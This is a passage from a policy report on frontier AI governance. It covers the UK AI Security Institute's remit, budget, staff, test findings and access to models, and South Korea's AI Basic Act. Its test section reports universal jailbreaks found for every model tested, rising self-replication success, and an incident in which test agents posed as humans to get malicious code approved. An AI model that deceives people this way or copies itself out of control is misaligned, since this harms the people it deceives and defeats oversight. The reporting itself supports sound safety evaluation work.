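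The second reading, the first full debate on a bill's principles, was set for 13 November but probably did not take place. On 19 November, the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake opened a debate that Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described as the first in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI. Lake called for binding rules on the most powerful systems, but a backbench debate cannot create them.

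### Burnham's warning

On 30 November Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that AI was at a "tipping point" and could soon improve itself without human direction. He acknowledged that the existing approach might not always be enough, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026). When Starmer launched his AI plan in January 2025, he promised to test before regulating. Burnham, his successor, spoke about frontier AI with much more alarm but still announced no bill to regulate its developers.

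Burnham wants other countries to agree on safeguards instead. Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he hopes its members will sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI that November. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he wants humans to be able to step in when AI goes wrong, developers to report incidents quickly, and independent experts to check how companies manage risks. For now he has asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluation.

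An international agreement could cover laboratories that British law cannot. But most of them are in the United States, so it would have to take part. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails. Even without his agreement, Britain could require incident reports and independent checks from companies that offer their models in Britain.

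## Britain's AI Security Institute: name, money, staff and testing

No statute protects the AI Security Institute (AISI), so ministers could have shrunk it after 2024 without repealing a law. They renamed it in February 2025, and that October they published a budget plan under which its funding would slowly lose value. A year later they announced a top-up much larger than the planned loss. The institute's access to models proved less secure than its budget. In September 2026 the press reported that the White House had asked two American developers to keep new models from British testers until the US government had examined them.

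### A new name and a narrower remit

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference, days after the Paris summit. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said the name matched what most people would expect such an institute to do. He described its staff as scientists who studied the most serious emerging risks, and named three: AI that helps with chemical and biological weapons, AI that helps with cyber attacks, and AI that undermines human control. He said they did not look into freedom of speech and were not "deciding what counts as bias or discrimination".

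The third risk, loss of control, is the best test of what the new name meant. "Security" suggests protection against hostile people, such as hackers and terrorists, while "safety" also covers unintended harm from a system. A strict reading of the new name would have left little room for research on loss of control, but Kyle kept that research. When an MP asked about the subject a year later, Narayan replied that many experts took the possibility seriously, and he pointed to the institute's research, according to Parallel Parliament.

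Security had also been part of the job from the start. The government's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, argued that only governments can test for national security risks, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. But it also gave the institute the broader aim of building "sociotechnical infrastructure" for understanding and governing advanced AI. "Sociotechnical" refers to studying a technology together with the people and organisations that use it. Research on biased software would fit that aim but not Kyle's description.

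In June 2026 the AI Security Institute gave seven examples of its research areas. Two concern misuse, covering cyber attacks and the safeguards meant to prevent misuse of a model. Three concern the behaviour of the systems themselves: alignment (whether they behave as intended), control (how to oversee them if they do not) and autonomy (whether they can copy themselves or evade control). The other two are AI's influence on people's views and society's resilience as AI spreads, and the list does not include bias or discrimination.

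The government's language changed more than the institute's work did. In a written statement of 24 February 2025, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025), the government said it had a responsibility "to defend our democratic way of life" and wanted democracies to keep their lead in AI. Most of the institute's research would have fitted its old name equally well. The new remit takes little away from work on catastrophic risk, but it disappoints anyone who hoped the institute would test models for discrimination.

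### A planned cut, then a larger top-up

In June 2025 the Spending Review, which sets departments' budgets for several years, gave the institute £240 million. The money was part of £2 billion for Clifford's AI plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. On 30 October the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published yearly figures that show the institute's funding falling from £66 million in the financial year 2025/26 to £60 million in each of the next four (DSIT, 2025), although the £240 million had looked like an expansion.

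The plan was therefore to cut funding by 9 per cent and then freeze it. If prices rise by 2 per cent a year, £60 million in 2029/30 will buy what about £55 million bought in 2025/26, which is 16 per cent less than that year's funding.

DSIT explained in a footnote to the table that the money was meant "to maintain current operations". That fell short of Starmer's commitment to enlarge the institute. As wages and prices rose, even current work would have become harder to pay for, so on paper the plan came close to dismantling the institute by default.

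The next Chancellor, John Healey, changed course and in late October 2026 announced an additional £120 million for the institute's testing, research and technical standards (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The Treasury did not specify the years, so the last column of the table below is only an illustration that assumes equal instalments over three years from April 2027.

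| Financial year | Planned budget | In 2025/26 prices (2% inflation) | With the top-up, in 2025/26 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | £66m | £66m | £66m |
| 2026/27 | £60m | £59m | £59m |
| 2027/28 | £60m | £58m | £96m |
| 2028/29 | £60m | £57m | £94m |
| 2029/30 | £60m | £55m | £92m |

The conclusion does not depend much on the assumption. Keeping the 2025/26 budget constant in real terms for four years would have cost about £277 million, £37 million more than the plan provided. The top-up is more than three times that gap. Even if the institute had to spread the top-up over ten years, its 2029/30 budget would be slightly above the 2025/26 level after inflation.

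These figures are plans, and DSIT warned that they were a guide, that it might move money between years and that actual spending could differ. The table begins in April 2025, three months after the baseline date, so £66 million is only the closest available figure for the budget at the end of 2024.

### Money that belongs to other bodies

Ministers often quote totals for AI security of which the institute receives only part. The trade association techUK counts more than £415 million for AI security in the autumn 2026 package (*Budget Bytes*, 2026). The institute's £120 million is 29 per cent of that. The rest includes £165 million for research on biological threats, £70 million for a centre that looks for weaknesses in the country's computer systems, and £60 million for automated cyber defence.

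According to Professional Security Magazine's *Budget comments* (2026), the Budget set aside £40 million for one of the new bodies, the National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond when AI agents go rogue. The institute studies how such agents behave before they cause an incident, so the two will need to share what they learn.

Alongside the biosecurity money, OpenAI and Anthropic are giving a new government laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using AI models. The laboratory is separate from the institute, but the gift makes one part of the government depend on companies whose products another part tests.

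The institute also reports giving more than £15 million in research grants. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a £5 million programme that offers up to £200,000 per project for work on misuse and on protecting critical systems from failure. Feryal Clark, then a minister for AI, introduced this safety fund as part of a plan for "driving economic growth". Another programme, the Alignment Project, has funded outside research since 2025 on making AI systems behave as intended. Foreign public bodies, companies and foundations contribute to it, so its total should not be added to the institute's budget.

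The budget also leaves out computing power. The institute has priority access to national computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, but it shares them with other researchers, so the figure does not measure what the institute can spend.

### Staff, leaders and a change of department

The institute reported more than 100 technical staff in June 2026, as well as separate teams for policy, operations and strategy. That figure is too imprecise to show whether the technical team has grown since 2024, but it does show that the cut planned in 2025 had not reduced the team to a token size by June 2026.

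Its leadership has changed more visibly. In June the interim director was Adam Beaumont, who had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. By September the director was Henry de Zoete. Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist in June but had left that post by 11 October, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). Such departures matter because the field is small and the companies being tested also recruit from it.

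The government also abolished the institute's parent department, the technology ministry, in July 2026. More than seven weeks later, it had still not settled where some of the ministry's functions would go, according to MLex's *UK govt details unfinished transfers after scrapping tech ministry* (2026). The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's work, has since answered press questions about the institute. Narayan holds posts in both the Cabinet Office and the new business department. Burnham also gave him a seat at the Cabinet table, which he said had "lifted the level of the conversation" about AI in government, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*.

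The institute has therefore moved closer to the centre of power, but it has not gained the independence from ministers that Kyle promised in November 2024. Parliament has also had trouble arranging a meeting with it. In July 2026 the Commons business committee asked for one, but it heard nothing definite until September and was then offered a date when its members were away. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), wrote in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament".

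### What the tests found

Narayan told MPs, in an answer that Parallel Parliament reproduces, that the institute had tested more than 30 models between its founding in November 2023 and late October 2025. That is a little more than one a month. The institute tests models both before and after release, so the total covers more than pre-deployment evaluations.

In December 2025 it summarised two years of this work in its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In a typical cyber test, a model has to find or exploit a weakness in software, and the testers rate the task by the experience a person would need to complete it. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* lists the main results:

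- Models completed about 50 per cent of apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2025, up from less than 9 per cent in 2023. In 2025 a model also completed, for the first time, a task that can require ten years of experience.
- They completed more than 40 per cent of software tasks that take a person an hour, against less than 5 per cent two years earlier.
- The length of some cyber tasks that models could complete without human direction doubled about every eight months.
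- Between two generations of models, the time testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting round a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours.

The biological findings came partly from laboratory work. Non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus with an AI model as with only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. In the institute's studies, models were also better than experts with doctorates at helping people troubleshoot failed experiments. A workable plan is only one step towards a weapon, but writing one used to require training that few people have.

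Models' success rate on tests of self-replication, in which a model tries to copy itself to other computers, rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years. The institute did not think models would succeed outside controlled conditions. They struggled, for instance, to get and keep access to new computers, and there was no evidence yet that a model had tried to copy itself unprompted.

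The most encouraging result is that testers took longer to find jailbreaks, but they still found a universal jailbreak for every system they examined. The strength of the defences depended largely on how much effort each company had put into them. There was less progress on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because users can remove the safeguards from their own copies.

Some of these figures were soon out of date. In April 2026 the institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos and found it "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model it had assessed. Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, quoted this in an open letter to business leaders, according to Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*. She added that the doubling time for frontier capabilities had fallen from eight months to four. The institute later put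 the doubling time for cyber tasks at under five months as of February and said the strongest models since then were improving even faster, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

Kendall used the Mythos result to urge companies to discuss cyber risks at board level and rehearse their response to an attack. The evaluation could therefore affect how businesses prepared, even though the institute had no power to restrict the model.

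In August 2026 the institute disclosed that its tests had gone wrong when agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took deceptive actions that nobody had asked for. One agent invented online identities and posed as a human to get approval to run malicious code on a live website, as The Indian Express reported.

Narayan said that the actions had failed and that the institute had caught and stopped them quickly. The institute described "sustained, potentially harmful activity directed at real people and organisations", which sounds more serious. Its disclosure of the incident helps other testers know what to look for. But the incident also shows that a safety laboratory can create the kind of danger it studies, and that government testers need strong containment as much as companies do.

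### The letter to the Prime Minister

On 30 November, Burnham warned of a "tipping point", relying on a letter that the institute published the same day at his request. The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. It found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

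The argument depends on how much AI research AI systems now do themselves. In August 2026 Claude did most of the work, under human supervision, on 26 per cent of Anthropic's research tasks, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to Inc. Russia's summary of the letter. At OpenAI, the average researcher was directing AI agents that did almost six eight-hour days of work every day. If agents write more code than people can check, companies will have to let other AI systems check it, and the errors those systems miss may carry over into the next generation of models.

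The letter also gives reasons its forecast could be wrong. A shortage of computing power or new training data could slow progress, and AI systems may remain poor at interpreting ambiguous experimental results. Many of the figures are the developers' own estimates. The institute depends on the companies for this information as well as for the models, so such a warning would be harder to write if a company stopped sharing it.

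The letter also raises a problem that earlier access to products cannot solve. Companies use models internally for months before releasing them, so an evaluation just before public release comes too late to inform decisions about that use, and companies may never release some models.

### How the institute gets models

The institute's access to models was already unreliable before the 2024 election, when it had failed to get some developers' models. By June 2026 access had improved. According to Westminster Brief, a minister told the Lords that the institute had been one of a handful of organisations with access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, before their release.

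That month, the US government temporarily restricted exports of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which barred foreign users from both models, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. British access now depended on US export policy as well as the companies' goodwill.

### The interruption of September 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the institute first. According to ITPro, the company had never before left the institute out of pre-release testing. Only approved partners could use Mythos 5.1, which limited the number of people who could misuse it. But its safeguards are looser than those of ordinary models, which gave outside testers a particular reason to examine it.

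British officials told the *Financial Times* that they feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. But the Cabinet Office replied publicly on 9 September that the institute was still working closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release only the previous week.

De Zoete told Liam Byrne's committee in writing that month that Anthropic had made clear "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model", according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. So Anthropic had not singled Britain out. He also wrote that the institute's relationships let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps", as Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes him. This is a weaker claim than access to every important model, since it would still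 be true if a company withheld one.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

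A senior American official said the aim was to secure US systems before the government's partners received the models. This is a serious reason, because a model that can find unknown flaws in software could help an attacker as soon as it leaks, and each additional tester adds to the risk of a leak. The official also called this "our policy with every new frontier model", but the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release three weeks earlier. Both can be true only if American testers had already finished with Astra, or if the White House had applied the policy unevenly.

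It is uncertain whether the request caused Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1. Butcher writes that it did, while Politico reported only that Anthropic appeared to have complied. Anthropic said it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to give more partners access, which suggests that the decision was not the company's alone. Bloomberg reported that the company gave the institute no explanation.

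Developers release a model soon after finishing it. If the US government reviewed the model first and used all of that time, British testers would receive it when the public did, too late for the developer to use their findings to fix it before launch.

### Testing resumes

On 11 October *The Telegraph* reported that the White House had reversed its decision after lobbying by Narayan. According to Reuters, he confirmed the next day that the institute was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". The Reuters report appears in The Indian Express as *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* and in French, under James's byline, as *Le Royaume-Uni a désormais accès aux tests de sécurité des derniers modèles*.

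In the same speech, Narayan said ministers had worked with the US government and the developers to "retain" access, at a meeting the King hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland and at the United Nations in New York (The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*). "Retain" implies that Britain never lost its access, which is hard to accept in full given the reported American request and the missing Mythos model. Ministers have never confirmed a wider loss.

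Narayan's example, Gemini 4 Argon, is a Google model, but the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. *The Telegraph* said that access to unreleased models from all three companies had resumed, but Narayan did not list all the models under test. His announcement therefore does not show whether the institute ever received Mythos 5.1.

When Bloomberg asked him how long the arrangement would last, he said that anyone who relies on another country's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. In the about six weeks between the launch of Mythos 5.1 and his announcement, Britain's access to models changed twice, while its budget, staff and law stayed the same.

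In its November report, the business committee instead called for a new regulator with legal powers to demand evidence and stop unsafe releases, with AISI remaining a separate technical adviser, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Keeping the two separate could protect the institute's working relationship with developers, whose engineers may speak more freely to scientists who cannot punish them. But the engineers might still become more guarded if they expected the scientists to pass everything on to the regulator.

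### Partners abroad

AISI belongs to an international network of similar bodies that governments launched in San Francisco in November 2024, just before the baseline date. Its ten founding members included the United States, Japan, South Korea and the EU. They first called it the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" without adding "security".

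As at the British institute, the work continued after the word "safety" was dropped. By July 2025 members had run three joint exercises, in which several institutes tested the same models and compared their methods. The third tested AI agents, including their ability to carry out cyber attacks. These exercises mainly improve the tests. For example, a model may refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in another language, which an institute that tests only in English would miss.

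Britain has since sought closer partnerships with countries other than the United States. In April 2026, Kendall told a London defence think tank that the geopolitical settlement of the past 40 years had "ruptured" (*Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*, 2026). According to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), she wanted to work on AI security with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, and said the evaluation of Mythos had made many countries eager to learn from the institute. She also promised that, at the institutes' July meeting, Britain would publish advice on evaluating models.

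Burnham went further on 30 November by offering the institute's expertise to other countries. The institute is to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, according to 10 Downing Street. It is also preparing voluntary standards for companies on monitoring advanced models, managing risks and being open about automated research. Other governments can adopt these methods freely, but they would need the developer's consent, and possibly Washington's, to use them on an unreleased American model.

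## South Korea's AI Basic Act: in force, with fines deferred

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, as planned. It places legal safety duties on developers of the most capable models, which Britain had only promised to do. But the government has suspended most investigations and all ordinary fines for at least a year, and when the Act took effect, the government believed that those duties covered no existing model.

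### Pressure for a delay

When the National Assembly passed the Act in December 2024, the Ministry of Science and ICT, which administers it, announced that it would take effect about a year after promulgation, giving companies time to prepare. Industry representatives wanted longer, and at a parliamentary hearing in February 2025 they asked for a grace period of two to three years, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time*. One legislator proposed postponing the law to January 2029, Seungmin Helen Lee (2026) reports in *South Korea's AI Basic Act* for the Stimson Center, a US think tank. In October 2025 Hwang Jeonga, a member of the governing Democratic Party, urged the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, to relax the provisions on investigations and fines. He replied that he was considering a grace period, according to The Asia Business Daily.

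The government kept the date and softened enforcement instead. The EU later did the opposite with its high-risk rules, when it moved the date.

The Act's duties on companies also survived. The official English contents list from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) shows the Act as amended on 20 January 2026, two days before it took effect, and includes all six articles on these duties. The articles that appear, from their numbering, to have been inserted since 2024 concern research institutes and help with the cost of using AI.

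### Labels and high-impact AI

The Act has three sets of duties, on transparency, high-impact AI and high-performance AI. They apply to companies that develop AI or use it in their products, including foreign companies with users in South Korea, but not to the users themselves.

The transparency duties affect the most companies. A company must tell users in advance if its product relies on generative or high-impact AI, and must label generated content. Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* explains that a chatbot can do this with a notice or logo on the screen. A downloadable picture needs either a visible mark or a machine-readable one with a notice in text or sound. Deepfakes always need a label that people can recognise. Andrew Eichen, who analysed the ministry's guidelines for the privacy association IAPP, writes that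 a logo must stay on screen throughout a generated video.

The law's "high-impact AI" category is the nearest equivalent of the EU's high-risk systems. The law lists ten areas, including energy, health care, criminal investigation, hiring, loans and education. A system in one of these areas counts as high-impact only if it could also significantly affect someone's life, safety or fundamental rights. Whether it counts also depends heavily on the role of humans.

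In the EU, a program that ranks job applicants will be a high-risk system because it profiles people, even if a recruiter makes the final decision. In South Korea, it generally falls outside the high-impact category if a recruiter with real authority reviews the result and decides. If the recruiter merely approves the program's ranking, the program is more likely to count as high-impact.

In that case, the developer and the employer must each manage risks, protect users, supervise the system and keep records for five years. They must also plan how to explain the system's results and publish the main points of their safety measures. They need only "make efforts" to assess its effect on fundamental rights.

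Companies decide for themselves whether their AI is high-impact, and can ask the ministry if they are unsure. The ministry had received only about ten such requests by mid-September 2026, according to 서울신문's *[단독] 생명·안전 침해 땐 'AI 책임' 부과… "한국, 속도 늦출 여유 없다* (2026). In January the government thought no domestic service qualified, although fully autonomous cars might in future, Jie (2026) reported in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. The duties on high-impact AI therefore resemble the EU's on paper but have so far applied to very few products, if any.

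### Safety duties for high-performance AI

A model has to meet three conditions to count as high-performance AI:

- Its training used at least 10^26 FLOP in total.
- It uses state-of-the-art technology.
- It could have a widespread and significant effect on people's lives, safety or fundamental rights.

The duties fall on the company that trained the model. Another company can take them over by changing the model substantially, for example by redesigning its architecture or building it into a high-impact system. Eichen sets out what the developer then has to do:

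1. **Identify risks.** The developer looks for errors, bias, security weaknesses and possible misuse, using past incidents and tests in which staff attack the model. It updates the written results every quarter.
2. **Assess them.** A group independent of the development, business and marketing teams judges how severe and how likely each risk is.
3. **Reduce them.** The developer deals with the most serious risks first and needs approval at a higher level for the larger ones. It then repeats the assessment to see whether the measures worked.
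4. **Prepare for incidents.** A dedicated team watches for early signs of trouble, such as a loss of control over the model. The developer must report a safety incident to the ministry within 24 hours of learning about it, describe its first response within seven days and report on the resolution within fifteen.
5. **File the evidence.** The developer sends the ministry its documents within three months of determining that the model meets the conditions. If a later change increases the risk, it has one month to send an update.

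The 24-hour deadline is stricter than the two to ten days in the EU's Code of Practice. However, much of the detail comes from guidelines, which are not legally binding. The developer also assesses its own model, and these steps do not require it to wait for the ministry's approval before release.

These duties may never have applied to anyone. According to Jie, the government believed in January 2026 that no model, Korean or foreign, met the conditions. That judgement predates Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra, so it doesn't cover the strongest models of the past year. Since then, there have been no public reports of the ministry placing a model in the category. Outsiders can't easily check the government's judgement, because developers seldom publish how much computation they used. Even if a model were known to exceed 10^26 FLOP, the ministry and the developer could disagree about the third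 condition.

### A model between the two thresholds

The Act as passed in 2024 left the computation threshold to a decree, so the Ministry of Science and ICT chose the figure after the baseline date. The ministry's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares the EU's 10^25 with the 10^26 in California's frontier AI law and adopts the higher figure, citing US practice and advances in technology.

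A model trained with 5×10^25 FLOP shows the difference. That is five times the EU's threshold and half the South Korean one.

| Training computation | EU | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| 5×10^24 FLOP | General-purpose duties; systemic-risk duties only if the Commission designates the model | No high-performance duties |
| 5×10^25 FLOP | Presumed to pose systemic risk: evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | No high-performance duties |
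| 2×10^26 FLOP | Same as for 5×10^25 | High-performance duties, if the model also meets the other two conditions |

The developer of the middle model must notify the European Commission and evaluate the model for risks such as help with cyber attacks. It can offer the same model in South Korea without doing either, though a chatbot built on it still needs notices and labels. A South Korean developer that sells the model in Europe must meet the EU's duties.

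No threshold existed at the baseline, so setting a high one does not weaken the law by comparison. But it was the ministry's most important decision about frontier safety, and it exempted models that the EU presumes to be dangerous enough to regulate. Kim and Omaar (2025), of the US-based Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, argue from the opposite side that such thresholds and labelling rules give companies more paperwork without making them more accountable. This is a fair objection to a compute threshold used alone, since computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do. The two further conditions partly address the objection, but they can only exempt models above the threshold, not bring in dangerous models below it.

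### What the grace period suspends

Accounts of the grace period differ because the Ministry of Science and ICT widened it. In November 2025 the ministry promised at least a year without fines and was still deciding how this would work. Its official statement of 21 January 2026 deferred both fines and "fact-finding investigations", according to MLex's *South Korea's landmark AI law to go into full force as planned* (2026). Cooley and Eichen mention only fines, as in the earlier plan.

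The grace period has an exception for serious harm. According to Digital Today, officials will still investigate in extremely rare cases, such as deaths, human rights violations or damage to the nation. *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for exporters from the US government's International Trade Administration, says the exception also covers fines. *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), by the law firm Shin & Kim, cites the ministry's releases and applies the exception only to investigations. The ministry may therefore investigate a fatal incident during the grace period, but the sources disagree on whether it would also impose a fine.

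Sources also disagree about corrective orders, which require a company to fix a breach. Shin & Kim count them as part of the suspended investigations, while Eichen says the ministry can still issue them. Both may be right, because the ministry keeps its legal power to issue orders but will rarely have the evidence for one if it does not investigate.

A company selling an app that makes realistic, unlabelled videos of politicians has been breaking the law since 22 January 2026. During the grace period, the ministry would normally just explain the rules to it through a help desk, which also advises companies anonymously. But officials could open an investigation if a video led to someone's death. The company's legal risk therefore depends on how much harm follows, even though the breach is the same.

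This exception comes too late for high-performance AI. The duties for such systems are meant to make developers find dangerous capabilities before anyone is hurt, but the ministry will generally investigate only afterwards.

### A maximum fine of 30 million won

The highest fine under the Act is 30 million won. At the exchange rates that Lee used in July 2026, that was about €17,000. The EU's limit for model providers is at least €15 million, almost 900 times as much, and for a company with a turnover of €2 billion it is about 3,500 times as much. (Lee herself makes the comparison with €35 million, but that is the EU's limit for banned practices.)

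The ministry can fine a company directly for some breaches, such as failing to tell users about AI or to appoint a domestic representative. For breaches of the labelling or high-impact duties, it first issues a corrective order and can fine the company only for disobeying it.

A fine of this size might persuade a start-up to add a missing label, which is cheap, but it can hardly persuade a frontier developer to keep an independent risk-assessment team, since one such employee costs more than €17,000 a year. Companies may still comply to protect their reputation or their relations with the government. The ministry's power to suspend an unsafe service, which Cooley describes, is a much stronger threat to a company with many South Korean customers.

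South Korea does impose heavy fines on technology companies in other fields. In June 2026 its privacy regulator fined the online retailer Coupang 624.6 billion won for leaking the data of 37.55 million people. That is more than 20,000 times the maximum fine under the AI Basic Act. In September the maximum fine for the worst privacy breaches rose from 3 to 10 per cent of revenue, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea raises data breach fines to 10% of revenue*. Criminal law is also stricter than the Act on some uses of AI, and people who make sexual deepfakes in order to distribute them can go to prison for five years.

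The low maximum fine is thus specific to the AI law. The Assembly wrote it into the Act in 2024, so it is part of the baseline. The grace period is a later change, which the ministry made in 2025 and extended to investigations in January 2026. Compared with the baseline, South Korea has kept the Act's duties but delayed enforcing them.

### Six evaluators at the safety institute

South Korea's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024, and Article 12 of the Act gives it a legal basis, which Britain's institute lacks. But it had only six people doing technical evaluations in September 2026, compared with 200 in Britain and 34 in the United States, according to 이데일리's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 '6명'* (2026). The British figure is higher than the "more than 100" technical staff that AISI reported in June, perhaps because the two counts include different jobs.

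If the South Korean institute tested as many models per evaluator as a British team of 100 did in its first two years, it would test about one model a year. This is a rough estimate, as some tests take far longer than others, but six people cannot examine every major release. The newspaper also reports that the institute has far less money and computing power than its British, American and Japanese counterparts.

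The wider budget has the same imbalance. For 2027, the ministry planned to spend less than 30 billion won on AI safety and trust, which covers more than the institute, and more than 6 trillion won, 224 times as much, on AI performance and infrastructure. *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (박, 2026) reported this from figures that a Democratic Party legislator had obtained.

A ratio like this can mislead, because data centres cost far more than safety researchers in any country. A smaller ratio would not prove that the institute had enough people. The number of evaluators, six, is better evidence that South Korea lacks enough capacity to check compliance with the duties in its law.

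Korea JoongAng Daily's *As Korea dives headfirst into AI growth, gov't barely dips toe* found that only two of the government's 533 AI projects in 2026 addressed potential harms, with budgets of 278 million and 1.14 billion won. The budget for all AI projects was 9.9 trillion won, three times the previous year's. The count may understate safety work because it includes only projects that directly mention adverse effects. A science ministry official pointed to one project on such effects in the 2027 budget proposal and said there were more if projects on safety and reliability were included.

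### The case for guidance first

Kim Kyeong-man, who heads AI policy at the ministry, defends the Act as a starting point. "The legislation didn't pass because it's perfect," he said in January, according to Jie. "It passed because we needed a foundation to keep the discussion going." On this view, officials should first find out where the rules are unclear and help companies follow them. Penalties for misreading a new law would mostly hurt small companies without lawyers.

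Companies did need help. In a December 2025 survey of 101 South Korean AI start-ups, 98 per cent said they were not ready to comply. The government was partly responsible for this, because the ministry had missed its own June deadline and published the first draft of its decree only in September 2025.

Frederico Costa, who leads AI and data policy in the region for Amazon Web Services, praised the approach in October 2026. He argued that duties work best once standards and guidance exist, and called guidance before enforcement "the right order" (심, 2026, *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례*). His company sells AI services in South Korea and gains from light enforcement, but the delay in European standards supports his point about timing.

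Critics answer that rules without consequences protect nobody. Lee recommends higher fines and phased enforcement instead of a longer grace period. Civil-society groups object that the Act does too little for people harmed by AI. The national human rights commission has warned that the decree's unclear wording will leave loopholes.

The EU's experience partly supports the critics, since more than 30 companies published no training summary in the year without fines. A ministry that hardly investigates will also learn little about compliance, because the companies that contact its help desk are likely to be the ones that already want to follow the rules. But the critics' case is weaker for high-impact AI, because companies do not yet know which systems count as high-impact. The ministry could address both concerns by enforcing the labelling rules first, since labels are easy to apply and check,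 and delaying enforcement of the duties that are still unclear.

### Amendments and the end of the grace period

Legislators have proposed both tightening and loosening the Act. According to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026), they introduced nine bills to amend it between 22 June and 3 August 2026. One, from the opposition People Power Party, would let the state designate and manage models that threaten national security or public safety. The government could use that power to partly fill the gap below 10^26 FLOP. A Democratic Party bill would make companies set limits in advance on what their AI agents may do. Another would drop the labelling requirement for simple edits, such as colour correction.

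The changes that have passed are less ambitious. Since 21 July, public bodies have had to give AI products priority when considering purchases, and the state has had to support people who struggle to use AI, according to *AI기본법 시행 반년…'세계 두 번째' 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (이데일리, 2026). On 13 October, the cabinet approved an amendment that requires government projects to share the training data they produce. It takes effect in April 2027, and *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과…데이터 연계·개방 의무화* (이, 2026) mentions no change to fines or the grace period.

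On 6 November the National AI Strategy Committee, which coordinates AI policy, adopted principles for future legislation. Under these principles, the government will usually amend existing laws rather than write new ones, and will act at once if a risk to life or basic rights is confirmed and no rule covers it. A new task force on superintelligence is to propose ten priority measures by June 2027, according to OhmyNews' *쏟아지는 AI 입법에... 정부, 일관된 '입법 틀' 마련*. In September Minister Bae rejected calls to slow down AI, saying South Korea was in no position to do so and should instead develop the technology responsibly.

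The ministry promised a grace period of "at least" a year, to 22 January 2027, and set no final date. Officials said at the start that they might extend it, depending on international standards and market conditions. An extension is plausible because the ministry is still revising its guidelines on high-impact AI. It aims to finish in January 2027 but allows itself until the middle of the year. If the guidelines are late, companies can argue that they need more time to work out which systems are covered. Developers of high-performance AI would have a weaker case for an extension, since the ministry has already published guidelines on their safety duties and very few companies can train such models.

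## Japan: a law without penalties and a growing safety institute

At the end of 2024 Japan had no binding AI duties for companies, so its government had none to weaken. In May 2025 parliament passed a law that obliges companies to cooperate with the government's AI policy but contains no penalties. In November 2026 the government outlined a bill that would add safety duties for the most capable AI services and penalties for providers that defy government orders. In the meantime the government gave J-AISI, its safety institute, far more money and let AI developers obtain some personal data without consent.

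### A law to promote AI

The Diet passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and all of it was in force by 1 September. Its full title refers to promoting the research, development and use of AI, and its purpose is to improve people's lives and develop the economy. In a November 2025 summary, the Cabinet Office, which coordinates AI policy, said the law was introduced because Japan was slow to develop and use AI and because many people felt uneasy about the technology.

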